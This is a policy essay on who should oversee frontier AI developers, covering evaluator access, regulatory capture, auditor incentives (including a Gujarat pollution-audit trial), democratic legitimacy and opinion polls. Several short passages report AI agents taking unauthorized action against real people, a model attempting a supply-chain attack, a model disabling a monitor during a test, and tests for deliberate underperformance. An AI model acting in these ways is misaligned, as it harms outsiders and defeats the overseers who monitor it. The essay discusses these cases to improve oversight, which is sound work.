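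Continuous access to logs of what the models send to outside websites would have worked better. A simple program could flag every form a model submitted to a government address, and a person could review each one the same day. Anthropic's own staff, METR or CAISI could use the program equally well. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could do this if their access included the logs and they knew to look for such forms.

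Detecting the tip would not have guaranteed that anyone told the police. The delay includes the time taken to detect the tip and the time taken to report it, and a faster alarm would have shortened only the former. A public overseer has an advantage in reporting, because the law can require a developer to report within days and punish it for waiting. California's current definition of a critical incident would probably not cover a false tip that harmed nobody, so lawmakers would have to widen it.

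Public testers can lose control of agents too. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In a follow-up, it examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that others rely on. The institute has since tightened its security. An overseer with deep access to dangerous models also needs someone to check its test environment.

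### A fair comparison

Nobody can yet tell how much of the difference between these organizations comes from skill and how much from access. A better comparison would give CAISI, the British institute and two private evaluators the same unreleased model, documents, logs and computing budget, and four weeks each to work. Beforehand, a separate group would plant 20 flaws in the model and its safeguards, such as a hidden ability or a way around a filter. The British institute has used a similar exercise, called an auditing game, to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately perform badly on tests.

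If one team found 16 of the flaws and another found 8, that would be fairly strong evidence of a difference in skill. A result of 12 to 10 could easily be luck, so the organizers would need to repeat the exercise with several models. They could also run a classified round to see whether cleared government staff found weapons dangers that everyone else missed.

The organizers should then give comparable teams only the published documents and ordinary access to the model. If teams with full access found an average of 14 flaws and teams without it found 5, while public and private teams did about equally well, lawmakers would have good reason to worry more about testers' legal right to see the logs than about whether the testers are public or private.

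## Whether overseers stay independent of the industry

An overseer with skilled staff and full access to a model can still go easy on the company that built it. A public agency may come to serve the industry it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. A private auditor may write favorable reports because its clients can replace it. Researchers have much better evidence about how to keep auditors honest than about how to prevent capture.

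### How an industry captures its regulator

*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used that term in it. Stigler argued that regulation of an industry is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." An industry can use the government's power to compel people, which no company has, to win subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

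Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. Suppose a rule keeps new competitors out of AI and earns six developers an extra $500 million a year each, or $3 billion in total. Higher prices cost 300 million people $20 each, or $6 billion, which is twice what the developers gain. No one would hire a lobbyist to save $20, but each developer could spend tens of millions of dollars on lobbying and still profit from the rule. An essay in ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson. He argued that small groups organize more easily than large ones, and few industries have as few companies as frontier AI.

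Stigler's best evidence came from trucking. In the early 1930s, trucks were taking business from the railroads, mostly on short trips, and every state limited how much a truck could weigh. Stigler compared the limits in 48 states and found that they were looser where trains made longer trips and so faced less competition from trucks. For each extra 100 miles in the average rail trip, the limit for four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. His tests on professional licensing were weaker, and he conceded that the results were "not robust."

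Stigler also overstated his case, as a later essay in ProMarket argues. Many rules cost an industry money, but he treated them as exceptions. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which regulation can make products safer and still favor large companies because they can afford to comply. For example, an established manufacturer can prove that a drug is safe and effective more easily than a small one can, and many small banks closed after Congress tightened banking rules in 2010.

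Regulatory capture could make AI rules stricter as well as weaker. A leading developer might welcome an expensive test that its smaller rivals could not afford. Ball thinks this is unlikely, since technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. OpenAI's call for licensing in 2023 is an exception, though the company wanted to exempt small developers. Applying the rules only above a spending threshold would exempt most startups, but not a well-funded newcomer.

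An industry can capture its regulator without corruption or even lobbying. Ball points out that regulators meet the companies constantly and often have to rely on their expertise. Suppose a model disables a monitor during a test, and an official has to decide whether this is a serious warning or a quirk of the test. If only the developer's employees can explain the result, the official will probably accept their explanation. After a few years of such conversations, the agency may see most problems the way the industry does.

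Career plans can have a similar effect. An evaluator who earns $190,000 and hopes for a job at a developer that pays several times as much has a reason to avoid antagonizing that developer. Nguyen and colleagues want stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules that make evaluation a profession instead of a step toward a job at a developer. They also describe a worry that the public members of FINRA's board can acquire conflicts of interest, so that the board comes to favor the industry even though the balance of seats stays the same.

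### Lobbies that want to hold AI back

Ball's larger worry about a central AI regulator is that other industries would capture it. AI threatens the income of some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics, including lawyers, doctors, teachers, financial firms and media companies. A single agency with general authority over frontier models would give them all one place to lobby for limits on what AI may do. Ball's example, for which he cites a Nevada bill, is a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. If a chatbot can draft a simple will for $5 and a lawyer charges $300 to review it, the rule removes nearly all the savings.

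The railroads Stigler studied set a clear precedent for this, since they used public rules to slow a new technology that was taking their customers. He also found that licensed professions were less likely to work for businesses, which have the means and motive to fight licensing laws. People who use a chatbot for legal or medical advice are mostly individuals, who would have trouble organizing against a review requirement.

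Ball wants legislatures to settle these disputes openly. But legislatures are subject to the same lobbying, since state legislatures passed the professional licensing laws and the Nevada proposal was also a bill. His argument is strongest against an agency with a broad mandate. A bar association, for example, would struggle to argue that badly drafted wills meet the July FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe. Congress could give a public agency a mandate as narrow as that of Ball's licensing commission.

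### How auditors come to please their clients

A private auditor faces more direct pressure when the company it audits chooses and pays it. The company wants to avoid a bad report, which could delay a release or help opposing lawyers, so it looks for an auditor with a reputation for leniency. An auditor that reports a serious problem may lose the client, and other companies will notice. A lenient auditor can also charge less, because it doesn't need to test thoroughly to write a favorable report. Careful auditors then lose business until they relax their standards or leave the market.

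Suppose a client brings an auditor $2 million a year in profit and would normally stay for another five years. If an honest but unfavorable report drives the client away, the auditor loses $10 million. If being caught giving a false favorable report would cost the auditor $50 million in lost business and penalties, the false report is more profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below 20 percent, because the expected loss is then less than $10 million. A government can make honesty more profitable by reducing what the auditor gains from keeping a client happy, by catching more false reports or by punishing them more severely.

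### A trial with pollution auditors in India

The best evidence on what works comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors since 1996. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial run with the state's pollution regulator. The trial covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit around the state's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat.

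The existing system was badly corrupted. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, while independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported readings just under the limit for 73 percent of plants, which made the plants look legal but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

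The researchers changed the rules for about half the plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings without warning, typically within two weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

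False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the change did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's focus on punishing extreme polluters. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution where plants expected the regulator to act on them. An honest AI audit would similarly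 achieve little if the law let the developer ignore it.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They also warn that the engineers who repeated the readings might have colluded with the auditors if the system had lasted longer.

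Gujarat later changed its audit scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's 2025 national rules also assign auditors at random, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports. But Mongabay India notes that the national rules don't address conflicts caused by how auditors are paid.

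Much of the Gujarat design would work for AI, with some changes. The trial had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, while an AI scheme might have five developers and three or four auditors. Repeating one in five annual audits would then mean one repeat a year for the whole industry, so repeating a fifth of the tests within every audit would be better. A second laboratory can measure a chimney again ten days later, but a developer may have changed its model by then, so it would have to preserve the exact version and the logs. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for complicated clients, such as large companies with difficult accounts. The same reasoning applies to AI, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works.

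### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Wall Street banks paid them to rate bonds that the banks had built from home loans, and the agencies gave many of these bonds their top rating, AAA. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the agencies rated more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and similar products as safe investments in the first two weeks of July 2007. On July 10, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds, and thousands more downgrades followed within months.

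In 2011, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* concluded that inaccurate AAA ratings were a key cause of the crisis. It listed the way banks paid for ratings as a significant reason for the errors, along with competition for market share, poor statistical models and too few staff. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission similarly called the rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown", as quoted in Bloomberg News' *The Bond Raters Still Need to Be Fixed*. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that four of the commission's members dissented from its report.

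The credit rating case applies to AI better than one might expect from the number of bonds, because there were few agencies and few main customers. Three agencies issued about 98 percent of all ratings. A small market should in theory make a good reputation more valuable, but Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent US history that this was not enough. They also cite a study of companies that had two ratings, one from an agency paid by the borrower and one from an agency paid by investors. The gap between the two ratings was larger when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. An AI auditor with three clients of equal size would have a third of its business at stake in each report.

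The Senate subcommittee also found that the law required some banks, pension funds and insurers to hold highly rated bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to inflate ratings so that these institutions could buy the bonds. Ball's safe harbor would create the same kind of demand, since a developer would want the certificate for its protection against lawsuits, even if nobody trusted it. Under California's law, a court can decide how much an audit is worth, so a careless one has less value.

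Bad AI audits would also be harder to correct than bad credit ratings. Mortgage defaults exposed the bad ratings within a few years, but a bad AI audit might go unnoticed until a disaster. The subcommittee suggested having the Securities and Exchange Commission rank the credit rating agencies by accuracy, Insurance Journal (2011) reported. A government could rank AI auditors by how many deliberately planted flaws they found, without waiting for real accidents.

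### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers check much of their company's work on the agency's behalf, but the company pays them and decides on their promotions. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX through this system in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down.

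In September 2020, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee, in its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, called the FAA's weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture." In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of responding employees who represented the FAA at the company said they had felt undue pressure. The committee's investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts after Boeing objected. In December 2020, Congress responded with a law that gave the FAA more control over who could represent it and penalized supervisors who interfered with the representatives' work.

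Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, and it was racing a foreign competitor, Airbus. An AI overseer would also depend on a few national champions racing foreign rivals. The Boeing case is a reason to worry about the internal team in the September White House accord, whose members would check their own employer's controls. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company would be in a better position, as long as the company could not cut their pay or end their contracts.

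The 737 MAX is also evidence that public oversight is not automatically independent, because the FAA had full legal authority and still deferred to Boeing. But American airlines went from 2009 until 2025 without a major fatal crash while the FAA relied heavily on manufacturers' employees, which suggests that such delegation can work. It seems to have worked better for familiar technology than for a new system whose dangers the FAA did not understand, and almost everything in frontier AI is new.

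### FINRA's enforcement record

The evidence on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, is more mixed. In 2009, a special committee of its board reviewed FINRA's failure to stop Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion through certificates of deposit from his offshore bank. The committee found that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The predecessor responded slowly partly because it was unsure whether the certificates fell under its authority, which is a different problem from favoritism. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the SEC had given little or no attention to some parts of FINRA, including its governance and executive pay.

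Critics say that FINRA protects its members. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, as saying that fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. If proper compliance costs $3 million a year and a firm instead pays a $5 million fine once every five years, breaking the rules saves it $2 million a year. Kahn also reports that FINRA did not label any high-risk firms "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although the consulting firm SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding misconduct, but it based its count on public records that others can check.

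The most relevant part of FINRA's record for AI is the complaint that it is lenient toward large firms, because an AI body would have only large members. The Stanford case also suggests that the law should give an AI body clear authority over models that companies use only internally, so that its staff don't hesitate over whether they can investigate a problem.

### How the AI proposals compare

The table applies the earlier auditing example to the main safeguards. The first three come from AI proposals and the last two from Gujarat.

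| Safeguard | Auditor's gain from leniency | Chance of being caught | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on fees that depend on results | Removes bonuses for good reports, but not repeat business | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Limits on industry staff | Weakens personal ties and financial interests | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| License revocation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher, if government is willing to use it |
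| Random assignment and central payment | Removes most of it | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Repeat checks | Unchanged | Higher | Unchanged |

The ban in California's SB 813 on fees that depend on the result is sensible but weak. In the example, the auditor stood to lose $10 million because an unhappy client would leave, and a flat fee would not change that. Rating agencies made a similar change in 2008, when they agreed with New York's attorney general to collect their fees upfront, but banks still chose which agency to hire for the next bond.

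Ball suggests requiring overseers' staff to sell their stock in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked for a developer off overseers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. SB 813 has no such cap. The stock rule is the easiest to justify. An evaluator with $2 million in a developer's stock would lose $100,000 if a bad report cut the price by 5 percent, and the overseer loses no expertise when the evaluator sells. A cap is riskier because so many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies. According to Kahn, the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. Ball's suggestions don't cover where evaluators work next. Requiring them to wait a year before joining a company they had tested would help, though the overseer might have to pay more to recruit people on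 those terms.

Before the trial, Gujarat had a penalty much like the license revocation in Ball's plan. The regulator could strike off an auditor that filed a false report and void its reports on other plants. Auditors also had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors still filed false reports on a large scale, because they had little reason to expect anyone to check. In the example, even if the cost of being caught rises from $50 million to $200 million, honesty pays only if the chance of being caught is at least 5 percent, and that chance may be close to zero if nobody repeats the tests.

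SB 813 could work better than it first appears, because a state agency still has to write the detailed rules. The agency must consider poor documentation and conflicts of interest when it decides whether to suspend an assessor. It could require assessors to keep enough records for another team to repeat some of their tests, and suspend those whose results the repeat tests did not confirm.

Random assignment would be harder in California because audits there are voluntary, so a developer that was assigned a strict assessor could cancel. In Gujarat, about 30 percent of plants did not file an audit even though they risked closure. Assignment would fit better in Illinois, where audits are compulsory, or in the Great American AI Act draft. Both currently let developers hire their own auditors, as does the White House.

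If auditors were assigned and paid from a central fund, a single developer could no longer reward a lenient one, but all five developers could still lobby together, perhaps for a smaller fund or for the government to approve only auditors they liked. Congress could make this harder by fixing each company's contribution in law and requiring the government to publish how often each auditor's results were confirmed by a repeat check.

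## Who has the right to decide

Skill and honesty don't give an auditor the authority to decide how much danger other people should live with. A surgeon, likewise, needs the patient's consent even when sure that an operation would help. Hadfield and Freedman argue that government has a technical deficit, because most of the expertise is in the companies, while companies have a democratic deficit, because they choose values on behalf of people who never picked them. Legitimacy, they write, "cannot be borrowed, purchased, or self-declared," so a company cannot appoint itself the public's representative, whereas a government can hire or license experts.

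Suppose a developer correctly estimates that releasing a model would save 10,000 lives through better medicine but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 1 million people. The expected deaths are 1,000, so the release would save a net 9,000 lives on average. Yet the people who might die never agreed to take that risk, and some of them had nothing to gain from the release.

### The democratic argument

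The argument for public control has four premises:

1. Training or releasing a frontier model can expose many people to serious harm, including people who never use it.
2. Those people have not agreed to the risk and cannot practically avoid it.
3. Nobody has the right to impose a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it, unless those people have some say in how much risk is acceptable, at least through elected representatives.
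4. A developer that decides alone gives them no say.

Therefore, a developer has no right to decide alone, however good its judgment is.

The third premise refers to elections because requiring everyone's consent would let a single person block every model. OpenAI accepts something close to the conclusion, writing that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms."

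The first premise is a factual claim that is false for most AI. A program that sorts holiday photos, for example, endangers nobody, so the argument supports special rules only for systems that could seriously harm outsiders.

The third premise is more controversial, since people impose risks on strangers all the time, for example by driving. But elected legislatures set speed limits and require drivers to have licenses and insurance, and drivers who follow those rules do not need permission for each trip. Similarly, a legislature could satisfy the premise by knowingly choosing to require disclosure and leave release decisions to developers. The argument rules out unlimited private discretion, but it does not show that an agency must approve every model.

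Members of Congress seem to disagree about how to govern frontier AI. The Senate refused to halt state AI laws, and members of Congress have since put forward rival plans for a federal regulator. A defender of self-governance could argue that Congress has known about these risks for years and, by doing nothing, has chosen to trust the companies. If so, the argument would be more convincing if members had agreed to leave the matter to developers.

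The argument about consent also applies to caution. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of Americans, 48 percent ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. Someone who dies waiting for a treatment did not consent to the delay, whether a company or a regulator caused it. Voters might accept more risk than a cautious developer would, so giving the public a say does not guarantee stricter rules.

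### Customers, voters and people abroad

The market makes AI companies answer to only some of the people their models affect. Customers can cancel their subscriptions, and shareholders can replace managers. This works fairly well when a chatbot gives bad answers, but influence in a market depends on money. A business that spends $10 million a year on a model matters more to the developer than 40,000 people who each pay $20 a month. A farmer who buys nothing has no influence, but an engineered pandemic would threaten the farmer as much as any customer. Shareholders also profit from a release, so they have a reason to accept risks that outsiders would reject. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to counter that pressure, but the public does not choose the trustees.

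A better objection is that public agencies are only loosely accountable to voters. Voters don't elect the director of CAISI, and they choose a president on dozens of issues at once. In an AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of US adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), but they cannot vote him out over it because the Constitution bars him from running again.

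Even a campaign promise may achieve little. Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation of the companies that build the most powerful models. By December 2025, the government was opting for a lighter approach than it had planned, according to *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025). In the United States, outgoing Republican Rep. Thomas Massie doubts that Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it," because technology executives fund politicians (*AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, Newsweek, 2026).

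Still, the loose accountability that elections provide is better than none. AI was an issue in the November midterms, and voters gave the Democrats control of both chambers. Officials are also far more accountable when they publish draft rules, answer comments and defend their decisions in court than when they telephone a company with a demand. Anthropic published its scaling policy while the White House kept its testing framework secret, so outsiders could examine the company's rules more easily than the government's.

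The hardest objection is that a decision made in Washington gives no say to people abroad, who make up about 96 percent of the world's population. The June directive against Anthropic's models, for example, covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States," including the company's own foreign employees, DW reported. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

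The EU can set conditions for models sold in Europe, but people in Kenya or Bolivia have no vote in Washington or Brussels, which limits whom any national regulator can claim to represent. Developers have a weaker claim still, because they answer to even fewer people. Hadfield and Freedman suggest a partial remedy in which governments would admit a model only if a verifier licensed somewhere in a trusted network had checked it. Countries without their own experts could then control sales at home, but would have no influence over training runs abroad.

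### The danger of state control

Many people fear the opposite problem, that a government will use its control of frontier AI against its own citizens. Mass surveillance used to require a lot of labor. Suppose an agency buys location records for 300 million people, and an analyst needs an hour to review one person's movements. Reviewing everyone once would take 150,000 analysts a year, and some of them might refuse or talk to a reporter. If a model can do each review for 10 cents, the job costs $30 million and needs only a few willing officials.

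According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026), the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, including bulk analysis of commercial location and browsing data. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful uses." In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software and called the company "radical left." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for hostile foreign entities.

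The democratic argument partly favors the Pentagon, since elected officials rather than company executives should set military policy. But "lawful" is a weak limit if Congress wrote the law before anyone could analyze everybody's data at once. Refusing to buy a product is also different from punishing its maker, as Judge Rita Lin pointed out in March when she temporarily blocked the measures. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude," and that the measures instead "appear designed to punish" the company (Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026)).

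The June directive is harder to interpret. eWeek reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that the NSA confirmed the problem, which would be a reasonable motive to act. But the White House gave Anthropic only about 90 minutes to disable the models, and the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Some observers suspected that officials were targeting Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. Outsiders had little way to tell whether the order was an honest safety measure or political retaliation.

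Partisan misuse might not require an order from officials. If a developer needs their permission for its next release, it could decide by itself to soften its model's answers about the president. But a developer free of any oversight could just as easily favor a candidate it liked, so sole control is dangerous whether officials or developers hold it.

### Dividing the power

Splitting the decision can reduce both dangers. A legislature can set the acceptable level of risk and forbid an agency from using its powers for other purposes, such as changing a model's political answers. Evaluators can report on the model, the agency can act on their findings, and a court can overturn the agency's decisions.

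Courts have so far split on whether the government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its work, though it had to defend its reasons before judges. Lin, the California judge, issued her temporary order 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court, but the June directive lasted only 18 days.

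Having several overseers makes abuse harder, but it can also make justified intervention harder. Suppose an agency and an independent panel would each block a safe model for political reasons 10 percent of the time, and would each recognize a dangerous model 90 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated and both must agree, they wrongly block only 1 percent of safe models but stop 81 percent of dangerous ones. If either can act alone, they stop 99 percent of dangerous models but wrongly block 19 percent of safe ones. A sensible compromise would let either body order a short pause and require both to extend it. Their errors would probably be related, though, if the same president could fire the members of both.

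Congress could also oversee the agency directly. Sen. Elissa Slotkin wants a bipartisan committee of both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy created in 1946, Newsweek reports. Such a committee could question officials in private about classified test results. Critics complained that the atomic energy committee, which Congress abolished in 1977, promoted nuclear power as eagerly as it supervised it, and an AI committee could do the same.

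Public records would make all these checks more useful. An agency that blocks a model could publish the order, its legal basis and a summary of its reasons within a few days, and give the secret details to a court and the congressional committee. Congress could also bar officials who negotiate military contracts with a developer from deciding whether it may release a model. Otherwise the government could use its power over releases to get better contract terms.

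### What the public wants

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey in which RAND researchers asked Americans whom they would trust with advanced AI. A nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults from RAND's American Life Panel took the survey in March and April 2025. The researchers asked how important it was that the most capable systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity," giving the US government and nonprofits as examples. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent answered 6 or higher, and 48 percent answered 10.

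Respondents agreed much less when the researchers asked whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" such systems. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common single answer. Sargent and colleagues interpret it to mean that the respondent had no opinion, though people who distrusted every option would have chosen it too. Among those who named an arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

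The question's wording matters because operating a model is different from overseeing it. Someone might want a company to run the model and a public agency to inspect the company, but the question did not include that option.

People who cared more about monitoring tended to favor international arrangements. Each extra point on the ten-point scale was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above." People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. In another survey, described in Fathom's *AI Governance*, Americans preferred international coordination to full US control over the country's path on AI by only 49 to 41 percent.

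By September 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, large majorities of Americans supported some kind of rules for AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,202 US adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. In the poll, 91 percent said it was "very" (74 percent) or "somewhat" (17 percent) important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. Another question found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, with 45 percent answering "none at all" and 29 percent "not so much." And 86 percent would require developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

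Other surveys asked more directly who should be in charge. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) covers a survey of 1,690 US adults in June, during the dispute over Fable 5. Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) describes a representative survey of 3,513 UK residents, and Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* gives the survey's results on oversight.

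| Survey | What people had to judge | Chose government | Chose companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 20% (federal) | 15% |
| Verasight (US) | Who should have final authority in a dispute over AI safety | 49% | 15% |
| Verasight (US) | Whether they trust the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety | 30% | 14% |
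| Computer Weekly (UK) | Whether government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, should oversee AI safety | Over 75% (including independent regulators) | Not reported |

Few Americans chose companies, however pollsters worded the question, while support for government varied far more. In Anthropic's survey, independent experts were the most popular choice, at 43 percent. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also found that Americans preferred international and independent scientific organizations, as well as national regulators, to the companies. But experts cannot compel developers unless a government gives them the power, and somebody has to appoint them.

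British respondents were clearer about the powers they wanted government or regulators to have. Nearly nine in ten thought it important that these bodies be able to stop the use of products that pose a risk of serious harm. In a more recent poll, 89 percent supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*.

### Why support for guardrails does not choose a regulator

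"Guardrails" could mean almost any arrangement. California's disclosure law and the approval requirement in Sen. Schiff's bill are both guardrails. Even the White House accord, signed two days after Quinnipiac finished its interviews, could count, because it promises internal controls and outside auditors. "Independent" standards could come from CAISI or from an industry-funded body. The 74 percent who distrust AI executives have given a reason not to leave everything to them, but they have not said who else should decide.

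Many people want government to act on AI but don't trust the government they have. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for government to keep AI under human control, yet few thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Verasight found that 81 percent would let the government block a model found to pose a risk, but only 49 percent would give it the final say in a dispute. If everyone answered both questions, at least 32 percent supported the power to block without choosing government as the final authority. They might want a court to be able to overrule a government agency, or they might be unsure.

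Pollsters also rarely ask people to weigh regulation against a specific drawback. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Some of these respondents presumably want guardrails too, but would oppose a six-month wait for a license.

Support can also depend on who proposes a policy. Verasight asked about a plan to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the American public, and told a random half of respondents that it came from Sen. Bernie Sanders. Among Republicans, support was 59 percent without his name and 48 percent with it. Voters' opinions of an AI regulator's sponsor and director could likewise matter as much as their opinions of safety rules.
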